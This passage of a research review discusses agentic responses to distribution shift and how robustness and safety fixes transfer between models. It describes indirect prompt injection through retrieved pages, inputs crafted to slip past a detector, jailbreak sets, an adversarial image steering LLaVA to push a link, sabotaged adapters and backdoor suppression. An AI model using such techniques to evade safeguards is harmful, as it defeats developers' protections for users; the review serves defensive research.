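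Wang and colleagues partly answer this by noting that fine-tuning on new facts is slow and expensive, can interfere with the model's existing knowledge, and misses everything that happens after it ends. These are good reasons to prefer retrieval for news, but they imply that the ceiling comes from cost and delay, whereas the paper describes it as intrinsic to storing knowledge in parameters.

The other argument concerns exact computation. Some tasks, such as multiplying two twenty-digit numbers or verifying a formal proof, allow no error. The paper's premise is that no reachable setting of the parameters can perform them exactly. This premise relies on theoretical limits for networks of fixed depth and on experiments from 2023, in which language models failed at exact symbolic operations beyond a modest size. Those experiments are three years old, so finding the limit for current models requires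 new ones. A model can also write out a long multiplication line by line, which gives it more steps of computation without any outside tool. Wang and colleagues classify this kind of decomposition as an agentic strategy, so by their definition a model that succeeds this way isn't a counterexample to the premise.

They call all this an argument sketch and acknowledge that a rigorous version would have to define "feasible" precisely. The definition depends only on whether some setting gets x right, and for any single question, some trivial network gets it right by giving the same answer to every question. Whether x is beyond the ceiling therefore depends entirely on which settings count as feasible.

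### Extending the reach

The paper next adds outside resources, namely searches, tool calls and referrals to a person. Let R be the set of inputs that a model can be made to handle by changing its parameters, and E the set that some sequence of these resources can handle, with or without the model's help. The paper defines an agentic system's reach as the union of R and E. This union always contains R, and it is strictly larger if the resources can handle at least one input that parameter changes can't. Wang and colleagues call this result "tautological by design".

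The result is easy to overinterpret because an input counts as within reach if a suitable sequence of actions exists, whether or not the system finds it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model can answer 80 of 100 questions and a search could answer another 15, so the agentic reach is 95. If the system picks the suitable response with probability p and otherwise gets the question wrong, its expected score is 95p. At p = 0.9 that is 85.5, better than the model alone, but at p = 0.8 it is 76, which is worse. The system has to choose correctly more than about 84% of the time before the additional reach improves the score. OCCAM's results show the same gap between what a good choice would achieve and what an available method of choosing achieves.

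### What counts as agentic

Not every system that uses a search engine qualifies. Wang and colleagues require four properties:

1. Perception: the system diagnoses whether and how an input is out of distribution, and for which stage of training.
2. Strategy selection: it uses the diagnosis to choose among at least two responses, including one that updates parameters and one that doesn't.
3. External action: at least one response uses something outside the model.
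4. Verification: it checks its output and goes back to diagnosis or selection if the check fails.

Possible responses include adapting the model, retrieving documents, using a tool, splitting the problem into parts, abstaining and passing the question to a person. If a doctor asks about a new drug for an unusual group of patients, an agentic system might detect that the drug is newer than its training data, search for the trial results, calculate a dose with a separate program, check the answer against the retrieved documents and refer the case to a specialist if the two disagree. A system that searches before every answer has the third property, but it does not select among responses or verify its answers.

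The second property is odd because it seems to exclude any agent whose parameters stay fixed, however well it searches and checks. Yet a caption in the same paper describes agentic methods as ones that keep the model fixed. Dropping the requirement would weaken the argument only slightly.

Wang and colleagues give three further reasons for such systems besides their larger reach. First, different shifts need different responses: a question about yesterday's news calls for a search, a twenty-digit multiplication for a calculator, and an unfamiliar kind of medical image for adapting the model. Second, generative models often give wrong answers that are fluent and confident, which a check might catch. Third, several shifts often occur together, and Wang and colleagues state that methods designed for one shift then degrade by more than the sum of the separate effects. The large study by Jeon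 and colleagues suggests the opposite, at least for image classifiers, since adding a second shift to a misleading correlation hardly lowered accuracy further. Splitting a mixed problem into parts may still be sensible, but this third reason for it is weak.

### Objections and concessions

The paper answers seven objections and gives way on two. It fully abandons the researchers' earlier claim that agentic methods include all model-centric ones. Better pretraining data or a robust training objective must be chosen before the system receives any input, so no action during use can replace that choice. The two approaches overlap only where an agent adapts its own model. Even a successful agent would therefore still benefit from a more robust model.

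Agents can fail in new ways. A search can return the wrong document, a tool can give a wrong result, and errors can compound over several steps. Wang and colleagues argue that these failures are easier to see, since a person can inspect a retrieved document but not a fact stored in billions of parameters.

They accept that scale helps but argue that larger models will not solve the problem, because no model of any size contains facts from after its training. They reject the charge that they have merely renamed retrieval and test-time adaptation, since neither technique decides when to use the other. They compare their framework to a self-driving car and the two techniques to its cruise control. They answer the concern that a framework covering text, images and graphs might be too abstract to be useful by saying that only the loop is common and that each kind of data needs its own detector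 and tools.

To address speed, the paper proposes running the full loop only when the diagnosis flags an unusual input. The last objection is that hardly any existing system meets the definition, which weakens the evidence for it. The paper concedes this but responds that partial examples are informative and that recent systems are moving towards meeting the full definition, a claim it labels as a prediction.

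### Attacks on the agent

Letting a model consult the outside world gives attackers new openings. An attacker may need only a public web page that the system might retrieve to carry out an indirect prompt injection. Wang and colleagues list this as a problem for future research, but it also weakens their argument about visible failures. The ability to inspect a document offers protection only if someone uses it and the document looks wrong, and an attacker will have written the document to look right.

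The plan for saving time has a similar weakness. If only flagged inputs go through the full loop, an attacker will try to craft an input that the detector does not flag, and that input would get the fast answer without a check.

Verification also isn't always independent of the model. The paper recommends, among other techniques, sampling several answers from a model and checking whether they agree. This catches random errors but not an error that the model makes every time, for the same reason that self-training could not correct SAM. Checking against outside evidence is better, provided that the attacker hasn't written the evidence.

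### Measuring the gain

The paper has no experiments of its own, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that current retrieval systems always beat fine-tuned models. They cite earlier findings about single parts of the loop: retrieval reduces made-up answers, models with tools can beat much larger models without them, and having a model check its own work helps most on the hardest inputs.

Two of the experiments on objects also measure how much an outside tool can help a fixed model. OCCAM leaves CLIP unchanged and adds a separate segmentation model. In the other experiment, Dev and colleagues took the nouns from a question about an image, used a separate detector to find those objects, and blacked out everything else before the main model saw the picture. On POPE, Qwen-2.5-VL improved from 78.7% to 81.9% and LLaVA-1.5 from 80.5% to 81.7%. On CV-Bench, which includes questions about where things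 are, both gained about one point. Deleting the irrelevant patches instead of blacking them out made CV-Bench results worse, probably because this disturbed the spatial layout.

A tool can add a few points to a model's score without retraining, and occasionally many more, as on ImageNet-D. It can also lower the score, as on ImageNet-9. Both procedures treat every input alike, with no diagnosis beforehand and no second attempt afterwards, so they do not show whether the full loop would have avoided the losses.

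Wang and colleagues call for benchmarks that separate the questions an adjusted model could answer from those that need outside help. A fair test of the coverage ceiling would have to let a fine-tuned model train on the same documents that the agent can search. It should also include some hostile documents among them, since an agent will encounter those in the open world.

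## Which fixes carry over from one model to another

OCRT runs on both SAM and CLIP, but Tang and colleagues had to train it separately for each. A developer who maintains a dozen models would rather make a fix once and use it in all of them. How close they can get to that depends on what is transferred from one model to another.

### What can move, and how to measure it

| What moves | What the receiving model needs | Work left to do |
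|---|---|---|
| A recipe, such as a loss function | A structure to which the recipe applies | A new training run |
| A component, such as an image encoder | A place for a part with the same kind of output | None, if the outputs also keep their meaning |
| A change to the weights | Weight matrices of the same shapes, and usually the same original weights | Little or none |
| A direction in activation space | Activations of the same width, or a map between the two spaces | Choosing how strongly to apply it |
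| Labels that another model produced | The same task and classes | Fine-tuning |
| Attention patterns | Matching layers, heads and image patches | A new training run |

To compare such moves, let s₀ be the receiving model's score without a fix, s_moved its score with a fix from elsewhere, and s_native its score with a fix made specially for it. The transfer ratio is

T = (s_moved − s₀) / (s_native − s₀).

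If a model resists 20% of attacks without a fix, 50% with a borrowed fix and 60% with its own, the borrowed fix gains 30 points and the native fix gains 40, so T is 0.75. The formula also works for attack success rates, where lower is better, because both differences change sign. T has the same form as the performance gap recovered in weak-to-strong training. It can be negative, and it can exceed 1 because the native fix may not be the best one available. T doesn't measure side effects, so any loss of ordinary accuracy has to be checked separately. It also requires a native fix for comparison, which many experiments lack.

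### A robust encoder inside a larger system

A component is easy to move between models when the rest of the system uses only its output. For example, LLaVA's language model receives image information only through the output of CLIP's encoder. FARE keeps the embedding of an attacked image close to the original CLIP embedding of the clean image, so LLaVA should describe both images similarly, and the rest of the system does not need retraining.

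Schlarmann and colleagues swapped encoders in this way in two systems, leaving all the other parts as they were. These are CIDEr scores for captions of COCO photographs:

| Image encoder | LLaVA, clean | LLaVA, attacked at 2/255 | OpenFlamingo, clean | OpenFlamingo, attacked at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 79.7 | 1.5 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 88.3 | 50.9 | 66.9 | 28.5 |
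| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 102.4 | 57.1 | 74.1 | 30.9 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 109.9 | 53.6 | 79.1 | 34.2 |

(The OCRT paper reprints the third row under the label "Ours", although the figures are FARE's. OCRT's own encoder scored 105.0 and 59.4 in LLaVA.)

FARE probably outperforms TeCoA on clean images partly because TeCoA lets the length of an embedding drift. Schlarmann and colleagues note that retraining LLaVA's connecting network could correct the drift, but they didn't retrain any part of LLaVA, so there is no native fix to compare with and T is unknown.

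Swapping the encoder reduces performance more on some tasks than on others. On clean images, LLaVA with the FARE encoder trained at 4/255 lost 11% of its caption score and about a quarter of its accuracy on questions about text in the picture, from 37.1% to 27.6%. Reading small print presumably relies on fine detail that adversarial training suppresses.

The new encoder also helped against attacks designed to produce a particular output. An imperceptibly altered photograph of a busy street made LLaVA tell the user to visit a web link when it used the original encoder, but LLaVA described the street when it used the FARE encoder trained at 4/255. Training at 2/255 did not stop every attack of this type. No image encoder can protect against hostile text, because text does not pass through it.

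### Reusing a change to the weights

Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data can make it more likely to comply with harmful requests. Repeating the safety training after every update is expensive, so Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGene*, tried to store its effect in a LoRA adapter that developers could use again:

1. They take a chat model with safety training and weaken the refusals of a copy.
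2. They train an adapter that makes the weakened copy answer harmful requests as the original does, while preserving its answers to harmless ones.
3. They compare each layer's activations on harmful and harmless prompts and keep the adapter only in the layers with the largest contrast. Keeping about 70% of the layers worked best.
4. To repair a fine-tuned version of the same model, they add α·ΔW to each selected layer, where ΔW is that layer's stored change. Only the number α is trained, on a few examples of safe behaviour.

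SafeGene was tested on five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, each fine-tuned for four tasks such as sorting news stories. On average, the original models gave harmful answers to 32.2% of harmful requests. Fine-tuning raised this to 39.9%, and SafeGene lowered it to 28.4%, with almost no change in accuracy on the tasks. The benefit ranged from 21.5 points for the smallest Qwen model to 4.4 for Llama-3-8B.

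Most of the benefit remains without adjusting α. On one benchmark, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers 49.6% of the time on average. Adding the stored change with every α fixed at 1 reduced this to 36.0%, and adjusting α reduced it to 34.6%, so direct reuse gave 91% of the adjusted benefit. This figure is not quite T because it compares direct reuse with an adjusted copy of the same module, not with full safety training for each fine-tuned model.

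The direction of change is more reliable than the absolute rates. In a sample of 2,400 cases for Qwen2.5-7B, a second automatic judge counted 80 successful attacks after fine-tuning and 11 after the repair. Its rate after fine-tuning was about 3%, compared with about 43% from the main judge.

SafeGene's module transfers from one version of a model to other versions of the same model, a narrower range than the word "transferable" in the paper's title might suggest. Its stored changes have to fit the receiving model's layers, and Wang, Kou and colleagues leave transfer between dissimilar architectures to future work.

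### Translating adapters that strangers made

*You Snooze, You Lose* (Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where someone downloads a finished adapter, say for medical questions, but has neither its training data nor any safety data. Their tool, NeWTral, is a network that takes an adapter's weights and returns corrected ones. They trained it on pairs of adapters, one trained only on specialist data and the other on the same data with safety examples mixed in. NeWTral learns to turn the first kind into the second.

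A version of the network that pushed hard towards safety mapped adapters from every specialism to nearly the same weights, which produced refusals but erased about half of the expertise. NeWTral therefore blends that network with a less aggressive one, and a small third network sets the proportions for each weight matrix.

The second adapter in each pair is a native fix, so this is one of the few experiments where T can be calculated. In the comparison with other methods, the untreated adapters gave harmful answers 71.4% of the time, the adapters trained with safety data 2.0%, and the translated ones 10.5%, so T is 60.9/69.4, or 0.88. Averaging the three safety judges in the full results gives a T between 0.85 and 0.90 for each of the five models with up to 27 billion parameters, but only 0.71 for Llama-3.1-70B and 0.65 for Qwen2.5-72B. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but they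 are the closest in size to what a serious user might deploy.

Those tests used the team's own adapters. A harder test used 14 adapters from a public website. Across all 14, the share of answers that were both harmful and coherent fell from 49.2% to 34.9%. The share of garbled answers hardly changed, so the improvement did not come from breaking the models. But the effect on individual adapters ranged from a drop of 47 points to a rise of 6. The two that failed to improve had many weight matrices whose shapes the translator could not handle. Another five were built for chat models, but Arazzi and colleagues ran them on the plain pretrained versions, so those results are weak evidence of how the adapters behave in normal use.

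No safety-trained versions of the public adapters exist, so T can only be bounded. A perfect native fix could have removed at most 49.2 points, so T is at least 0.29. If native training had left 2% harmful answers, as it did in the team's own tests, T would be about 0.30. That is a steep fall from 0.88, and it came from using the same translator with adapters made by different people.

Each base model also needs its own translator, because the networks inside NeWTral fit particular matrix shapes. The method for building one worked on four model families.

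Arazzi and colleagues offer a reason why repairs to weights carry over poorly from one model to another. For each of eight specialisms, they computed the correction that safety training made to the adapter. The average cosine similarity between the corrections for two specialisms was 0.028, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. They conclude that no single fixed correction can make every adapter safe.

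The measurement does not support a claim this strong. It shows that training produced a different correction each time, but a network can reach the same behaviour through many different weight changes, so the correction for medicine might still work on a legal adapter. SafeGene's stored change worked across four tasks without adjustment, although it had an easier starting point, chat models that had already had safety training. The direct test would be to add one specialism's correction to another's adapter and count the harmful answers.

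The effects on activations were much more uniform. Translation shifted the activations for harmful prompts strongly along one direction, computed beforehand from the base model, and shifted those for harmless questions much less. If different weight changes all produce the same shift in activations, it may be better to transfer that shift than the weight changes.

### Directions in activation space

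As a language model processes a prompt, each layer adds to a running list of numbers for each token. The length of this list is the model's width. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, find a safety direction by running 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts through a model and subtracting the average activation of the second group from that of the first. They scale the result to length 1, call it ŝ, and build it permanently into every weight matrix W that writes to the running list:

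W′ = W + α ŝ w̄ᵀ,

where w̄ is the mean of W's rows and α sets the strength. For an input x, the new matrix adds α(w̄ᵀx) times ŝ to the old output. There is no training involved.

A direction from one model fits another only if the widths match. Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B have the same width, so the team exchanged their vectors. The table gives the success rates of three sets of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals:

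| Receiving model and attack set | No vector | Own vector | Other model's vector | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, DAN | 32.3% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 1.00 |
| 14B, HarmBench | 7.2% | 1.6% | 0.9% | 1.13 |
| 14B, WildJailbreak | 81.2% | 43.9% | 34.5% | 1.25 |
| 32B, DAN | 42.0% | 21.7% | 28.7% | 0.66 |
| 32B, HarmBench | 18.4% | 12.2% | 12.5% | 0.95 |
| 32B, WildJailbreak | 83.3% | 72.6% | 76.9% | 0.60 |

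The 14B model did better with the 32B model's vector than with its own. Abu Shairah and colleagues suggest that the larger model has a clearer representation of safety. They may be right, but the receiving model seems to matter more than the vector's origin. On WildJailbreak, the 32B vector lowered attack success by 46.7 points in the 14B model and by only 10.7 points in the 32B model.

Equal width alone wouldn't make this result likely, because two separately trained networks could represent the same idea along quite different coordinates. The two Qwen models belong to one family and probably learned from similar data, which may have kept their coordinates aligned. The experiment also has no control with an unrelated direction of the same strength, so it doesn't show how much of the effect depends on using the right direction. General knowledge scores barely moved, though the 14B model lost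 about two points on yes/no reading questions with either vector.

A vector computed in the target language can be a poor standard for judging one transferred from another language. For Yi-6B, the team computed one vector from English prompts and another from their Arabic translations, then tested both on harmful requests in Arabic. The Arabic vector raised the refusal rate from 34.6% to 50.9%, while the English vector raised it to 77.8%.

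When the widths differ, a learned map can take a direction from one space to the other. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe two such experiments. In the simpler one, Lee and colleagues took the embeddings eᵢ and e′ᵢ that two models give to the same 100,000 tokens and found the matrix M that minimises

Σ ‖M eᵢ − e′ᵢ‖².

A direction v in the first model then becomes Mv in the second. Seven directions from Llama 3 models with 1 or 3 billion parameters had about the same effect in the 8-billion-parameter model as that model's own directions.

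In the other experiment, Oozeer and colleagues planted a backdoor in a small Qwen model and found a direction that suppressed it. They then used a small neural network to transfer that direction to a larger Qwen model and to a model from a different family, a Llama with 3 billion parameters. The backdoor's success rate fell from about 100% to under 5% in both target models, within two percentage points of the rate with native directions, meaning those found in the target models themselves. That puts T at about 0.98 or higher. For other behaviours, such as refusal and flattery, the transferred directions usually performed within 5% to 10% of native ones.

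These would be the most impressive transfers, but the figures come second-hand from a paper that argues for a policy. Upadhyay and colleagues, who include Oozeer, want laboratories to release small "analog" versions of their largest models so that outsiders can develop fixes on them, and their case depends on fixes transferring well. They describe Burns and colleagues' weak-to-strong experiments more favorably than the original paper does. They report that a small model's labels recovered over 90% of GPT-4's performance, well above the share of the gap that Burns and colleagues typically recovered. The transfers also involve models of at most 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the largest models that the policy is meant for.

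Sometimes it is more useful to know whether a fix survives fine-tuning of the same model. Abu Shairah and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model on ordinary instructions, which cut its refusal rate on harmful requests from 99.8% to 82.7%. Adding the safety direction afterwards raised the rate only to 85.5%. When they added it before the same fine-tuning, the model still refused 98.6% of harmful requests. They tested only one model, but developers who release weights for others to adapt would do well to try adding the direction before release.

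### Labels from another model

Labels make the fewest demands, because the two models need nothing in common except the task. In *Machine Vision Therapy*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) used a multimodal language model, which accepts both images and text, to correct CLIP's mistakes on shifted data. The procedure has five steps:

1. CLIP labels a set of unfamiliar images.
2. People label three images per class. Comparing these with CLIP's labels gives a table of how often CLIP mistakes each class for each other one.
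3. For every remaining image, the multimodal model first sees two examples. If CLIP said "wolf" and often confuses wolves with huskies, the examples are a wolf marked as a true wolf and a husky marked as a false one. The model then has to say whether the new image shows a wolf.
4. The program averages the model's probability for "true" with CLIP's own confidence. Above 0.6, CLIP's label stands. With a probability of 0.3 and a confidence of 0.7, the average is 0.5, so the program asks the same sort of question about other likely classes and takes the one with the highest probability.
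5. CLIP is fine-tuned on the corrected labels.

The last step matters because the multimodal model can be around a thousand times slower than CLIP. These are accuracies for a large CLIP model:

| Test images | CLIP | Fine-tuned on the human labels only | Corrected labels | CLIP after fine-tuning on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images that mislead classifiers (ImageNet-A) | 69.3% | 70.8% | 71.2% | 75.1% |
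| Sketches | 59.4% | 60.0% | 59.0% | 61.4% |
| Objects from unusual viewpoints (ImageNet-V) | 51.8% | 53.6% | 62.1% | 68.8% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 76.4% | 77.5% | 53.0% | 79.2% |
| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | 13.4% | 15.2% | 25.0% | Not attempted |

In every row with a final score, CLIP ended up more accurate than the labels it was trained on, as the student models did in the weak-to-strong experiments. The digits are the oddest case, because CLIP improved by almost three points even though nearly half of the corrected labels were wrong.

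The method is not fully automatic because it needs three labels per class, or 3,000 for a dataset with a thousand classes. Labelled examples from a different domain worked about as well, so a developer might not need new ones for each shift. There is no comparison with fine-tuning on true labels for all the images, which would be the native fix, so T is again unknown.

The quality of the teacher limits how much the student improves. When Otter, a weaker multimodal model, supplied the corrections, the gain on unusual viewpoints fell from 17 points to 4. On the wildlife pictures, three quarters of the corrected labels were wrong, and Huang, Liu and colleagues did not fine-tune CLIP on them for fear of making it less accurate. Both multimodal models date from 2023. Current ones recognise far more, so the same method should work better now, but the teacher still has to recognise things in the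 new domain that its student doesn't.

### Copying attention

A model can also copy part of how another model works instead of its answers. In each layer of a vision transformer, several attention heads determine how much each image patch draws on every other patch, using weights that add up to 1. In attention transfer, a randomly initialized student network learns to classify images while also matching a pretrained teacher's attention weights, without copying any of the teacher's features.

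Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, compared this with training a network from scratch and with fine-tuning all of the teacher's weights. The networks were small and learned 100 of ImageNet's classes. To measure how well a student's attention weights q matched the teacher's weights p, Ponnock used the divergence

Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ),

which is zero for a perfect match. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 in place of 0.7 and 0.3 give a divergence of 0.02. The students that copied attention averaged 0.017, against 1.65 for the fine-tuned networks, so the copy was nearly exact.

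Robustness was slower to arrive. Ponnock measured it as the share of ordinary accuracy that a network keeps on four shifted versions of ImageNet. Networks trained from scratch kept about 42% and fine-tuned ones about 49%. Taking fine-tuning as the native fix gives these transfer ratios for three runs of attention transfer:

| Run | Epoch at which accuracy stopped improving | T at that point | T after the full 300 epochs |
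|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 145 | 0.23 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 220 | 0.57 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 290 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

Researchers often stop training early, and one who did so here could have reported almost any value of T. In the run Ponnock examined most closely, the attention pattern had settled by epoch 24, but the share of accuracy kept under shift continued to rise almost until the end. So the copied pattern can't be the robustness itself, though it may help the student eventually learn robust features.

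Ponnock also deliberately changed the attention pattern by adding a penalty that made different patches attend to more varied places. This shifted the property by half the difference between the two kinds of transfer, but robustness did not change consistently. With three runs per setting, the experiment could have missed an effect of a few percentage points.

The result also depends on the measure. Networks with higher accuracy tend to keep a larger share of it under shift. The stricter definition of effective robustness counts only the accuracy under shift beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts, and by that definition the trend with longer training reverses. On images with noise, blur and other corruptions, the students that copied attention did slightly worse than even a network trained from scratch, which would make T negative. Ponnock had only one network trained from scratch and one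 fine-tuned network for that test.

### Do attacks move more easily than defences?

Measured by average effect, attacks do not clearly carry over better than fixes, although security researchers often find that an attack made for one model also works on others while defences have to be rebuilt. When Schlarmann and colleagues exchanged attacked images between LLaVA and OpenFlamingo at 4/255, the same ratio, with damage in place of benefit, was 0.80 for attacks moved to LLaVA and 0.91 for attacks moved to OpenFlamingo. Many of the ratios for fixes are also high, at 0.65 to 0.90 for NeWTral on the team's own adapters and 0.60 to 1.25 for the exchanged Qwen vectors.

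An attacker needs only one attack to work, while a defence has to stop them all. An attack is also just an input, so any model that accepts images or text will accept it, whatever the model's width or the shapes of its matrices. Suppose an attacker brings ten attacks from another model, each with an independent 30% chance of working on the new one. The probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. If a borrowed defence fixes nine of the new model's ten weaknesses, it will stop 90% of attacks chosen at random, but none by an attacker who looks for the tenth weakness.

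If this explanation is right, a defence moved to another model should do well against fixed attacks and badly against an attacker who searches for ways around it. NeWTral's results fit this prediction. On fixed harmful questions, repaired models gave harmful answers 12.2% of the time, according to one judge. Against PAIR, an automatic attack that keeps rewriting a prompt in response to refusals, the figure was 27.9%. Arazzi and colleagues also simulated a malicious publisher who has a copy of the translator and designs an adapter to cancel its corrections. This sabotage removed the whole benefit of repair. The adapter still answered 85.0% of harmful questions after repair, whereas without the sabotage, repair cut the rate from 82.5% to 2.5%.

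This test is incomplete because native defences also become less effective against an attacker who knows them. Showing that the transfer itself weakens a defence would require running the same adaptive attack against a borrowed and a native defence on the same model, which none of these experiments did. The exchanged Qwen vectors, for instance, were tested only on fixed sets of prompts.

Attacks transfer between LLaVA and OpenFlamingo because both use the same encoder, so a defence built into that encoder should protect both. FARE's encoder did so without either system being retrained. Transferring a defence is harder when two models share no parts. An attacker can try an old input on the new model, but a defender has to find a map or train a translator between the two models, or apply the defence's recipe from scratch.
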